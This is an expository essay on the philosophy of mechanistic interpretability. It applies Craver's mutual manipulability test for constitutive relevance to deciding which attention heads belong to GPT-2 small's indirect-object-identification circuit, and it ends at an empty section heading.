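# Constitutive relevance and mutual manipulability as tests of which components belong to a neural network circuit

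## Circuits, mechanisms and the question of which parts belong

A part's activity is constitutively relevant to a behaviour of the whole when the part belongs to the mechanism for that behaviour. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where the standard examples are biological. For instance, the contraction of the heart muscle is constitutively relevant to the circulation of the blood, but the sound of the heartbeat is not. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also need grounds for deciding which pieces of a network belong to a circuit, the set of pieces that carries out a given task.

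### A circuit in GPT-2 small

After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a 2019 language model called GPT-2 small predicts the name "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how it does this. They called the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name, and generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

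GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Twelve layers update the residual stream in turn, each with twelve attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, reads the residual stream at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed copy of what it read to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with high weights. The MLP computes a nonlinear function of the residual stream at each position separately.

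Heads and MLPs only ever add to the stream. Its final state is therefore a sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

*h*₁₂ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*₁₂ + *m*₁₂)

Here *h*₀ encodes the input tokens, *a*ᵢ is the combined output of the heads in layer *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the output of that layer's MLP. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The network uses the final state at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

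Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A simple way to get the answer is to find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 heads together do roughly this, and sorted those 26 into seven classes.

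| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to signal, by a second route, that "John" has occurred before |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
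| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last position, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength, but it is good for the name movers. They put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The role of the negative name movers was less clear, and the 2022 paper speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions. Later work by McDougall and colleagues, on which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) draws, identified one of the two as a copy-suppression head, which pushes down a token that earlier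 heads are about to copy.

Wang and colleagues also confirmed a prediction of the account. If the network finds the answer by dropping the duplicated name, it should make more errors when both names are duplicated. When they inserted a second mention of the right name ("Mary had a good day"), the network rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

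### Drawing the circuit and scoring it

To draw a circuit, researchers first treat the whole network as a graph. The nodes are the units that compute something, here attention heads at particular token positions, and the edges are the routes by which one unit's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and the edges between them. Definitions differ on which subgraphs count as circuits. Wang and colleagues require the subgraph to be "responsible for" the behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit in its glossary as a subset that can fully recreate what the network does on its own. Much of the difficulty in deciding which components belong to a circuit comes from confusing responsibility with sufficiency.

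Researchers mostly use two kinds of experiment to test which components belong to a circuit. Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero or its average over other inputs. Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how much the behaviour changes.

Ablating every head outside a circuit also lets researchers run the circuit by itself. The circuit is faithful to the extent that it then behaves like the whole network. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, where *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference of the whole network and *F*(*C*) is that of the circuit alone. For their 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the whole network's average logit difference of 3.56.

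That is a respectable score, but it does little to determine which heads belong in the circuit. In the same paper, a naive circuit about half the size, without the negative and backup heads, had a smaller gap of 0.1. The whole network is also perfectly faithful to itself. Using faithfulness to decide which parts belong therefore requires a second criterion that keeps the circuit small. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) include one in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* by scoring an explanation on both faithfulness and complexity.

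Newer results on the same task involve even fewer heads. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token with those from a second sentence that had a different answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model prefer the second sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two each. Across ten training runs of Pythia-160m, another small model, the smallest set the search found ranged from one head to five, though every run solved the task with at least 91% accuracy.

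The findings of three heads and 26 heads are compatible, because three are enough to carry the answer at the last position, while many more help work it out. But competent experiments on this one network have now given at least three accounts of which heads are the components of this behaviour, and more experiments of the same sort will not show which one answers the question.

### Phenomenon, mechanism, component

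Philosophers of science had already been working on this question, using cells and brains as examples. These philosophers, known as the new mechanists, hold that much of biology explains phenomena by describing mechanisms, and they have defined "mechanism" in several ways. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, found that the main definitions differ more in wording than in content. All describe a physical system of at least somewhat organised parts whose interactions bring about or constitute some phenomenon.

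The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, here completing the sentence with the right name. The mechanism is the set of parts whose organised activities are together responsible for the phenomenon. A component is a unit that may belong to the mechanism, such as a head, a neuron or a connection between two of them.

Organisation matters because not every whole with parts is a mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, which weighs the same if two grains are swapped, with a mantle clock, which stops if two of its parts are swapped. A transformer resembles the sandpile only superficially, in that the final state of its residual stream is a sum. What a name mover head adds to that sum depends on where it attends, which in turn depends on what the S-inhibition heads wrote earlier.

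Whether a head is a component of a mechanism always depends on the phenomenon being explained. Induction heads were already known to continue repeated patterns. After seeing A followed by B, they raise the score of B when A appears again. In the sentence about Mary and John, their output points to the first "John". The same head can therefore belong to two mechanisms and do a different job in each.

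Three recent works apply this philosophy directly to neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, which left room for such work.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a trained network much as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into sub-functions and assigning these to parts. Their case study is a group of neurons that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The group spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and nobody designed it. They are persuaded that its discoverers described it correctly because one of those researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the proposed structure, and it responded to images much as the original did.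 This test supports the proposed organisation as a whole but is less informative about a single doubtful neuron, since including or omitting it might make little difference to the rebuilt version. Kästner and Crook say that an explanation should cover the "functionally relevant" components, meaning any structure that serves to achieve a specific function in the system, so which components belong depends on what counts as serving a function.

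*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a position paper by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), adopts the new mechanists' definition and draws two lessons from it. First, the search for a mechanism begins with a careful description of the phenomenon, so studies of outward behaviour are part of the work rather than a rival to it. Second, a network need not have one true decomposition. Biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think the choice between heads, neurons and more abstract units should likewise depend on the researcher's goals.

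Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lean toward the opposite view. They hold that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour on a given range of inputs, and argue that this explanation is unique. They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues measured, requires the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's own activations layer by layer. A circuit could be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful, for instance if it produces "Mary" through steps that the intact network does not use.

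The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a reader depends on that reader's concepts and purposes. Pluralism about units does not make membership arbitrary either. Once a researcher has chosen to work with attention heads and has named the phenomenon, there may still be a right answer about whether head 9 in layer 9 belongs to the circuit.

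### Causes and parts

One can explain a behaviour by what came before it or by what goes on inside it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with memory. Answering "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?" requires a history that includes the growth of certain brain regions and parents' conversations with their children. Answering "How do human beings encode episodic memories?" requires a description of the working parts and their organisation. Philosophers call the first kind of explanation etiological and the second constitutive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the word "mechanism" covers both, applying to the antecedents of an end state and to the components of a whole.

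For GPT-2 small, an etiological explanation would describe the training text and weight adjustments that produced name mover heads, while a constitutive explanation would describe what those heads do. The distinction is a little harder to draw in a transformer because everything inside it happens in sequence. If the phenomenon is only the final word "Mary", then each head is an earlier cause of it. If the phenomenon is the whole process of completing the sentence, from prompt to answer, then the heads' activities are stages of that process, and it would be odd to call them its causes. Calling the heads components makes sense on the second reading.

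Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define an entity or activity as constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it is part of the mechanism that gives rise to that phenomenon. This definition does not provide a test for identifying those parts. The obvious candidate is causal relevance, which would count a component as part of a circuit if the behaviour depends on it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), for example, describes circuits as the portions of the graph that are "causally responsible" for a behaviour.

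If everything that makes a difference to a behaviour counted as part of its circuit, the circuit would include too much. When the computer running GPT-2 small loses power, the model outputs no name. The power supply therefore makes a difference to this behaviour, as any name mover does, but it makes the same difference to every other computation on the machine, so it doesn't explain why the answer is "Mary" rather than "John". It is a standing condition, something the behaviour needs but which doesn't change as the behaviour occurs. The prompt would also count, since changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer, but the prompt is the mechanism's input and not part of it.

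A circuit diagram can leave out the power supply, but it is harder to decide which parts of a neural network to leave out. Wang and colleagues included only attention heads in their circuit. When they ablated the MLPs one at a time, the network still did the task well, except when they ablated the first. When they ablated every MLP after the first, it could not do the task. The behaviour therefore depends on the later MLPs collectively, though the circuit includes none of them. These MLPs may only keep the residual stream in a form that the later heads can use, which would make them like the power supply, or they may process the names, in which case the circuit is missing some of its components. We would expect performance to collapse in either case, so the ablations do not settle the question, which Wang and colleagues left to future work.

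Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue more generally that an experiment establishes a component's causal relevance when changing the component changes the behaviour. It does not establish the component's causal role, meaning the operation it performs, because several accounts of that operation may predict the same effect. The roles of single components also do not amount to a mechanism until someone has worked out how they depend on one another. The paper proposes stating the supposed operation in advance and deriving from it where and when an intervention should have effects, and which quantities it should leave unchanged. A power supply would fail this test, but an MLP might pass if someone had a definite hypothesis about what it computes.

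Correlation is weaker evidence than causal relevance that a part belongs to a mechanism. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person works on a mental task, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the rise does not by itself make blood flow part of the explanation of how the person does it. To get beyond correlation, an experimenter has to intervene without affecting the outcome by another route. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm. An experimenter who pushes the needle down by hand and changes nothing else can learn that it does not cause storms. Lowering the air pressure to move the needle would not show this, because air pressure affects the weather independently of the needle. Pushing the needle by hand is close to an ideal intervention, a change to one variable that can affect a second variable only through the first.

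By this standard, neural networks are very good experimental subjects. A researcher can overwrite the output of one head and leave every weight and every other input unchanged, so any later difference must have passed through that output. Few experiments on brains allow this much control. However, as *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains, the definition requires that the experimenter be able to manipulate the two variables independently. Two heads in the same layer meet this condition, but a head and the network's completing of the sentence may not, because the head's activity is part of completing the sentence.

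## Craver's mutual manipulability criterion

Craver published his test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book on what separates good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones. It concerns a part X with an activity φ, and a whole S with a behaviour ψ. As Craver and colleagues restate it, φ is constitutively relevant to ψ if three things are true:

- X is a part of S.
- Some change to φ changes ψ.
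- Some change to ψ changes φ.

Craver made "change" precise with ideal interventions, an idea he took from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation:

- CR1: If an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, then ψ takes the value *f*(φ₁).
- CR2: If an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, then φ takes the value *g*(ψ₁).

The functions *f* and *g* can have any form that isn't constant, since the part and the whole must each make some difference to the other. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) also allows the result to be a probability distribution, which suits noisy systems such as brains. Philosophers call CR1 the bottom-up condition and CR2 the top-down condition.

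The criterion fails without the requirement that X be a part of S. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, gives the example of tiredness and sleep. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired. Each causes a change in the other in turn, but neither is a component of the other.

CR2 is the more controversial condition. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene ideally on a whole with respect to its parts. In practice, scientists test CR2 by getting the whole to produce its usual behavior and checking whether the part changes.

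### Three kinds of experiment

Craver based the criterion on experiments that neuroscientists already do. Craver and colleagues illustrate these with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Touch neurons, including one called ALML, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which passes through other neurons to the muscles. To find out whether ALML belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter can disable it, tap the worm's head and see whether the worm still retreats. The experimenter can also stimulate ALML with an electric current, without touching the head, and see whether the worm retreats. A third option is to tap the head of an intact worm and record from ALML during the retreat. Disabling and stimulating the neuron test CR1, while recording from it tests CR2.

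The worm is a schematic example, but Kaplan describes a case with real data. In the 1960s Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues vibrated the skin of awake monkeys at 5 to 50 cycles per second and recorded from the part of the cortex that handles touch. Some neurons fired in time with the vibration. This did not show whether the monkeys used that firing to judge the vibration or it merely accompanied the judgement. Thirty years later, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical pulses delivered straight to those neurons. The monkeys did as well as before. Kaplan thinks neither result would have been enough alone, but that together they are strong evidence that the neurons are components.

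All of these experiments have counterparts in a language model. Ablating a head inhibits it, patching in its activity from another run can stimulate it, and recording its output while the model completes a sentence tests CR2. Craver's book also mentions a fourth kind of experiment, in which the experimenter prevents the behaviour and observes the parts, but he set it aside because neuroscientists rarely do it. To do it with GPT-2 small, the experimenter only needs a prompt in which no name occurs twice.

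### What the criterion is meant to exclude

Craver wanted to exclude two kinds of things from mechanisms. One is the sterile effect, an activity that accompanies the behaviour but makes no difference to it. For instance, most photons absorbed by the retina start the process of seeing by changing the shape of a pigment molecule, but some only warm the tissue, which doesn't contribute to seeing.

Craver's main example of a sterile effect is the rise in blood flow during a mental task, which satisfies CR2. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote the passage in which Craver rules it out on the grounds that preventing the rise would not stop the person from doing the task. One objection is that a brain region without blood soon stops working. Kaplan replies that the rise comes slightly later than the neural activity, so suppressing only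 the delayed rise would leave the performance intact. He assumes this result and does not report an experiment. The reply is convincing for a single brief response, but in a task that lasts several minutes, the delayed blood from one burst of activity arrives in time to supply the next.

The criterion is also meant to exclude background conditions, such as the power supply of the computer running GPT-2 small. Kaplan's clearest example is gravity. In a 1993 experiment, people who had practised reaching for targets in normal gravity repeated the task at about twice and about half normal gravity. Both changes affected the path and accuracy of their reaches, so gravity satisfies CR1. But reaching does not change gravity, so gravity fails CR2.

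The heart is harder to exclude. Stopping it interferes with recognising objects, along with nearly everything else a person does. Kaplan excludes it because stimulating it does not alter object recognition in a corresponding way. Yet Craver's condition requires only that *some* change to the part changes the behaviour, and stopping the heart meets that condition. The heart may even satisfy CR2, since it beats faster when someone recognises a snake. Read literally, the test for recognising snakes would then include the heart. To exclude it, the criterion must require either that inhibition and stimulation both alter the behaviour in corresponding ways, as Kaplan does, or that the part's activity stay within a similar range in all the experiments, as the 2021 revision does.

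### Is passing the test necessary?

Craver's most explicit statement, which Baumgartner and Casini quote, has two halves. If a researcher can change the whole by changing the part and change the part by changing the whole, the part is relevant. If the researcher can do neither, the part is irrelevant. Let B mean that bottom-up manipulation works, T that top-down manipulation works, and R that the part is constitutively relevant. Then:

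(B ∧ T) → R

(¬B ∧ ¬T) → ¬R

The second line is equivalent to R → (B ∨ T), so passing at least one test is necessary for relevance. Passing both is sufficient, but the criterion does not determine whether a part that passes exactly one is relevant.

In a 2017 paper, Baumgartner and Casini read Craver as defining a part as relevant if and only if it passes both tests. That would require a stronger second line, ¬(B ∧ T) → ¬R. Craver and colleagues reply that Baumgartner and Casini put the negation in the wrong place, and that Craver repeatedly called mutual manipulability sufficient for relevance and gave counterexamples to its being necessary. Craver and colleagues are right about the logic and about the book's formal statements.

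Baumgartner and Casini have a better argument, based on how Craver used the test. Blood flow passes the top-down test and fails the bottom-up test, so by his own rule its status should be undetermined, but he excluded it on the bottom-up failure alone. He also wanted good explanations to describe "all and only" the relevant components, and a test that leaves mixed cases open can't identify exactly those components. They conclude that the book makes most sense if passing the test is necessary as well as sufficient for constitutive relevance.

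That may be the best reading of the book, but it gives a worse criterion, as two examples from Craver and colleagues show. A person's two kidneys both regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, but removing one usually doesn't change the concentration because the other can regulate it alone. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the axle that joins the pedal cranks. Without it, pedalling would not move the bicycle, but the bracket does not change as the bicycle moves, and adjusting it cannot drive the bicycle. Craver and colleagues count each kidney and the bracket as components, though each fails one of the tests.

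Rewording the criterion would not reconcile these examples with the exclusions. A kidney gives the same two results as blood flow, since each changes with the behaviour but removing or suppressing either one alone makes no difference to it. The bracket gives the same two results as gravity, since the behaviour depends on each but changes neither. Craver and colleagues want to include the kidney and the bracket, and Kaplan wants to exclude blood flow and gravity. No rule based only on these two results can give all four verdicts, so "undetermined" is the right answer for mixed cases, and ruling out blood flow takes further evidence.

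Even the rule for irrelevance is too strong if brackets count as components. Suppose two bolts hold the bracket in place and either one would be enough on its own. Removing one bolt changes nothing, and neither bolt changes as the bicycle moves. Each bolt would then count as irrelevant, although together they hold the bracket on.

### A toy network

An invented network of seven units makes it possible to check every case. The input *x* is 0 or 1. Unit *u* copies *x*, and units *d*, *a*, *b* and *c* copy *u*. Unit *k* is always 1 and unit *e* is always 0. The output is

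*y* = *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*)

so the intact network outputs 1 when the input is 1 and 0 when it is 0. Removing a unit means setting it to 0, and switching it on means setting it to 1, while the other units work as usual.

| Unit | Does removing it alone at *x* = 1 change *y*? | Does switching it on alone at *x* = 0 change *y*? | Does it vary with *x*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
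| *d* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *a* | No | No | Yes |
| *b* | No | No | Yes |
| *c* | No | No | Yes |
| *k* | Yes | No | No |
| *e* | No | No | No |

Only *u* passes all three tests. Unit *d* passes the criterion as Craver stated it, because removing it changes the output and it varies with the input. Switching *d* on alone doesn't change the output, since *a* and *b* are still 0. Kaplan's discussion of the heart implies that components must pass both the inhibition and the stimulation test. By that standard *d* would not qualify, even though the network can't output 1 without it.

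Units *a* and *c* have identical rows, so a researcher who had only the table could not tell them apart. But *a* helps produce the output, with *b* as its backup, while *c* feeds into nothing. Unit *a* is like a kidney, and *c* is like blood flow. Removing *a* and *b* together would reveal the difference. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small create the same problem for anyone who ablates the name movers and looks only at the output.

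The output depends on *k*, but *k* never varies, so it could be analogous to either the bracket or gravity. Under Craver's rule, *u* and *d* count as part of the circuit, *e* does not, and the other four units are undetermined. These three classifications are correct, but they cover fewer than half of the units, even though the network's entire wiring is known.

### The extended mind

Philosophers have already tried to draw a disputed boundary with the criterion, in the debate over extended cognition, which asks whether some thinking takes place partly outside the brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that it does, using the imaginary case of Otto, who has a memory disorder and finds his way around Manhattan with a notebook. They regard the notebook as part of Otto's memory, while their critics regard it as a tool that his brain uses. Each side relied on an account of cognition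 that the other rejected. Kaplan proposed mutual manipulability as a neutral test because it requires no definition of cognition.

Kaplan first applies the criterion to animals. Geckos stick to walls through weak forces between their foot hairs and the surface. Changing the surface changes the grip, but gripping does not change the surface, so Kaplan leaves the wall out of the mechanism. Tuna swim faster than their muscles alone should allow because they exploit swirls of water, including some that they make with their tails. Kaplan counts the swirls they make as components, but not ocean currents, which the fish cannot affect. He provisionally includes Otto's notebook too, because changing an entry would send Otto to the wrong street and Otto rewrites entries as he goes. Whether the notebook meets the criterion depends on which phenomenon is being explained, since storing an address changes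 the notebook but looking one up does not have to.

Kaplan also writes that something that fails the test may still be a component. If that is right, he was not justified in excluding the wall or gravity just because they fail it.

Kaplan and three co-authors later drew on laboratory evidence about fish that had existed since the early 2000s. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022) cites recordings in which black surfperch shed rings of water that push them forward, while the rings of the slower bluegill sunfish point sideways and help little. For the bottom-up condition, the paper cites an experiment in which fish swimming among artificial swirls kept pace with less muscular effort. The evidence fits Kaplan's view but does not quite complete the test, because the swirls in the second kind of experiment were made by the researchers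 and not by the fish.

The human case that both sides discuss most is a 1995 experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They often looked at the pattern once before picking up a block and again before putting it down, although one look would have been enough if they had memorised the block's colour and position together. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, the task took about three times as long. Doing the task therefore changes people's eye movements, and restricting those movements slows the task. Kaplan concluded that supporters of extended cognition have objective grounds for counting eye movements as components.

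Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, object that Kaplan leaves out the parthood requirement. They argue that if he restores it, he must already know whether eye movements are part of the cognitive process, which is the question at issue. They also think a test that gives only a sufficient condition would be unfair, because successes would count in favour of extended cognition but failures couldn't count against it. Most generally, they claim that experiments can't settle the matter, because any data that fit a model in which eye movements are constituents also fit one in which the same causes act separately on the eye movements and on the cognitive process. The choice between the models then depends on virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power, on which the two sides are also likely to disagree.

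Krickel answers the objection about parthood by pointing out that, in Craver's sense, a part only has to take place within the region of space and time that the behaviour occupies. A mouse's digestion is in this sense part of its swimming through a maze, but nobody thinks it is part of the mechanism. So even if eye movements are parts of copying, they may or may not be components. Gillett and colleagues accept this answer and call Kaplan's omission regrettable.

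But Krickel also found that arm movements pass the test, a problem that parthood does not solve. Restraining a person's arms disrupts the copying, and changing the pattern changes how the arms move. Kaplan had said that arm movements seem to be background conditions, but the criterion gives him no grounds for treating them differently from eye movements. Neither side thinks that these arm movements show that cognition extends beyond the brain. Krickel suggests counting only components that would be needed however researchers measured the ability. People could describe the pattern aloud instead of moving blocks, for example, and would then not need their arms. Gillett and colleagues think that eye movements plausibly pass this further test.

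They also rework the block-copying case with the 2021 revision of the criterion, but say they are not arguing for or against extended cognition. The criterion has not settled that debate, though the debate did establish that what belongs to the mechanism depends on how one describes the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is copying blocks, eyes and arms both belong. If it is remembering the pattern, one must first decide which parts of the performance count as remembering. Researchers face a similar choice with GPT-2 small. The name mover heads clearly help the model output "Mary", but if the phenomenon is working out which name occurs only once, they may be more like the arms, carrying out the result.

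## Can one intervene on a whole separately from its parts?

Condition CR2 of Craver's criterion requires an ideal intervention that changes the behaviour of the whole and thereby changes the part. From 2012 onwards, several philosophers argued that no such intervention is possible. If they are right, a neuroscientist who taps a worm's head and records from its neurons is still doing a good experiment, but not the one the criterion describes.

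### What makes an intervention ideal

The definition comes from Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, and Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, quotes it in full. A variable I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- I1: I causes X.
- I2: I acts as a switch. For some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
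- I3: Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I4: I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path bypassing X.

In the barometer example, I is a push on the needle, X is the needle's position and Y is the storm. A push too weak to override the air pressure fails I2. Lowering the air pressure to move the needle fails I3. If the experimenter pushes the needle down only on days when the pressure is already low, the push fails I4, since storms would have followed anyway. Philosophers call an intervention surgical if it affects Y only through X, and fat-handed if it also affects Y along another path.

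Woodward used interventions to define causation. X causes Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y while the experimenter holds fixed every variable that is not on a path from X to Y. On this theory, anything an ideal intervention on X can change is an effect of X.

### The argument

Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches them. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The folding supervenes on these processes, meaning that it cannot differ unless at least one of them differs. Like most mechanists, Baumgartner and Gebharter also assume that constitution is not a kind of causation. They then argue as follows:

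1. Suppose the cell processes are components of the folding. By CR2, there must be an intervention I that changes the folding, Ψ, and changes each process.
2. By I1, I causes Ψ.
3. Because Ψ supervenes on the processes, any change in Ψ comes with a change in at least one of them, Φ. Changing I therefore changes Φ too, so on Woodward's theory I also causes Φ.
4. I could cause both in only three ways:
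   - (A) I → Ψ → Φ
   - (B) I → Φ → Ψ
   - (C) Ψ ← I → Φ
5. In (A) the folding causes its own component, and in (B) the component causes the folding. Both contradict the assumption that constitution is not causation.
6. In (C) neither causes the other, but I reaches Φ along a path that bypasses Ψ, which I3 forbids. So I is not an ideal intervention on Ψ with respect to Φ.

An experimenter might look for an I that changes the folding through some other process without changing Φ. That could satisfy I3, but CR2 would still fail because it requires Φ to change. A touch on the leaf, like everything else that makes the leaf fold, is therefore a common cause of the folding and the potassium release.

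Nothing can pass the test, so if passing is necessary for being a component, nothing is a component of anything. If passing is only sufficient, the criterion rules nothing out but never identifies a component. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, attributes the difficulty to the models themselves, which contain non-causal relations as well as the causal ones that ideal interventions were designed for.

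The argument is usually raised against top-down experiments because supervenience runs in one direction. A part can change without the whole changing, but the whole cannot change unless some part does. However, a bottom-up experiment that changes the whole leads to the same three diagrams, since I then causes both variables and neither causes the other. The argument therefore applies to CR1 as well.

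In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Gualtiero Piccinini objects that critics overlook Craver's adaptation of Woodward's definition of an intervention to parts and wholes. In the discussion below that post, Baumgartner replies that Craver's version also forbids a path to the second variable that bypasses the first, which is enough for the argument. Craver and colleagues answer that the critics conflate questions about meaning, evidence and metaphysics, but their revised criterion no longer requires interventions on the whole.

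### Is constitution a kind of causation?

Bert Leuridan had already reached a different conclusion in 2012, that constitutive relevance is a form of causal relevance that holds between levels. Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss his view at length. Leuridan accepted that if ideal manipulation implies causation, then mutual manipulation implies causation in both directions. Diagrams (A) and (B) are then possible, and the criterion can be satisfied.

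If constitution is causal, every component forms a causal loop with its whole, and influence passes around the loop instantaneously. Craver and William Bechtel had argued that constitution cannot be causal because causes are distinct from their effects and come before them, whereas a part overlaps its whole and changes along with it. Kistler thinks the argument from distinctness is weaker than it looks. When David Lewis ruled out causation between things that overlap, he meant wholes that exist as soon as their parts do. A molecule is not such a whole, because it doesn't exist until its atoms are bonded. Kistler leaves open whether constitution is causal, but keeps to the usual view that it is not.

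In practice, no experiment seems to have the form of diagram (A). A touch acts on the mimosa's cells directly rather than through the folding. Leuridan's proposal makes the criterion consistent but does not identify any top-down experiment that would satisfy it.

Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, described the conflict as an inconsistent triad of Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's criterion, and the view that causation between levels is incoherent. Leuridan gives up the third, but Romero argues that the conflict is only apparent, because experiments that link a whole and a part are fat-handed interventions. They change both at once, so they don't imply that either causes the other. This describes laboratory practice better than Leuridan's loops do. However, many things share causes with a whole without being components of it, so a fat-handed experiment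 can't establish membership on its own.

### Is the second path a problem?

Condition I3 is meant to rule out rival explanations, such as the air pressure in the barometer example. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* argues that a part and its whole are not rivals in this way. Someone who pushes a cart full of groceries also pushes the groceries. It is one push whether we describe it as acting on the cart or on its contents. On Piccinini's view, the path from the push to the groceries is partly causal and partly constitutive, so there is no second causal path of the kind I3 excludes.

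Baumgartner answers that the groceries are a poor example, because the cart's movement causes theirs. He also asks for a definition of a mixed path, and points out that on Woodward's theory the intervention still counts as a cause of both variables. Krickel adds that it hardly matters whether we count one path or two, since the intervention necessarily changes both variables at once.

Woodward took a view close to Piccinini's in a 2015 paper. An intervention on X, he wrote, should count as an intervention on whatever X supervenes on, so the experimenter need not control for it separately. He revised two of the conditions accordingly:

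- I3*: Every causal path from I to Y goes through X or through something on which X supervenes.
- I4*: I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path bypassing both X and the things on which X supervenes.

Under these conditions, touching a mimosa is an acceptable intervention on its folding. One objection is that the revision credits wholes with causal abilities that belong only to their parts, which Blanchard (2023), quoted by Kistler, calls "over-inclusion". Suppose that only one of the twelve heads in a layer affects the model's answer. If an experimenter changes the layer's total activity by changing that head, the revised conditions make the whole layer a cause of the answer. This is a serious fault for anyone trying to separate the components from their neighbours.

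Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, raise a more serious problem with the revised conditions, which allow a second path only if it runs through something on which the whole supervenes. To know that an experiment meets these conditions, the experimenter must already know that the part belongs to the mechanism, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out. Piccinini and Woodward are right that the second path is harmless when the part is known to be a component, but when that is in doubt, the path may be a rival explanation of the result.

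### Fat-handedness as evidence

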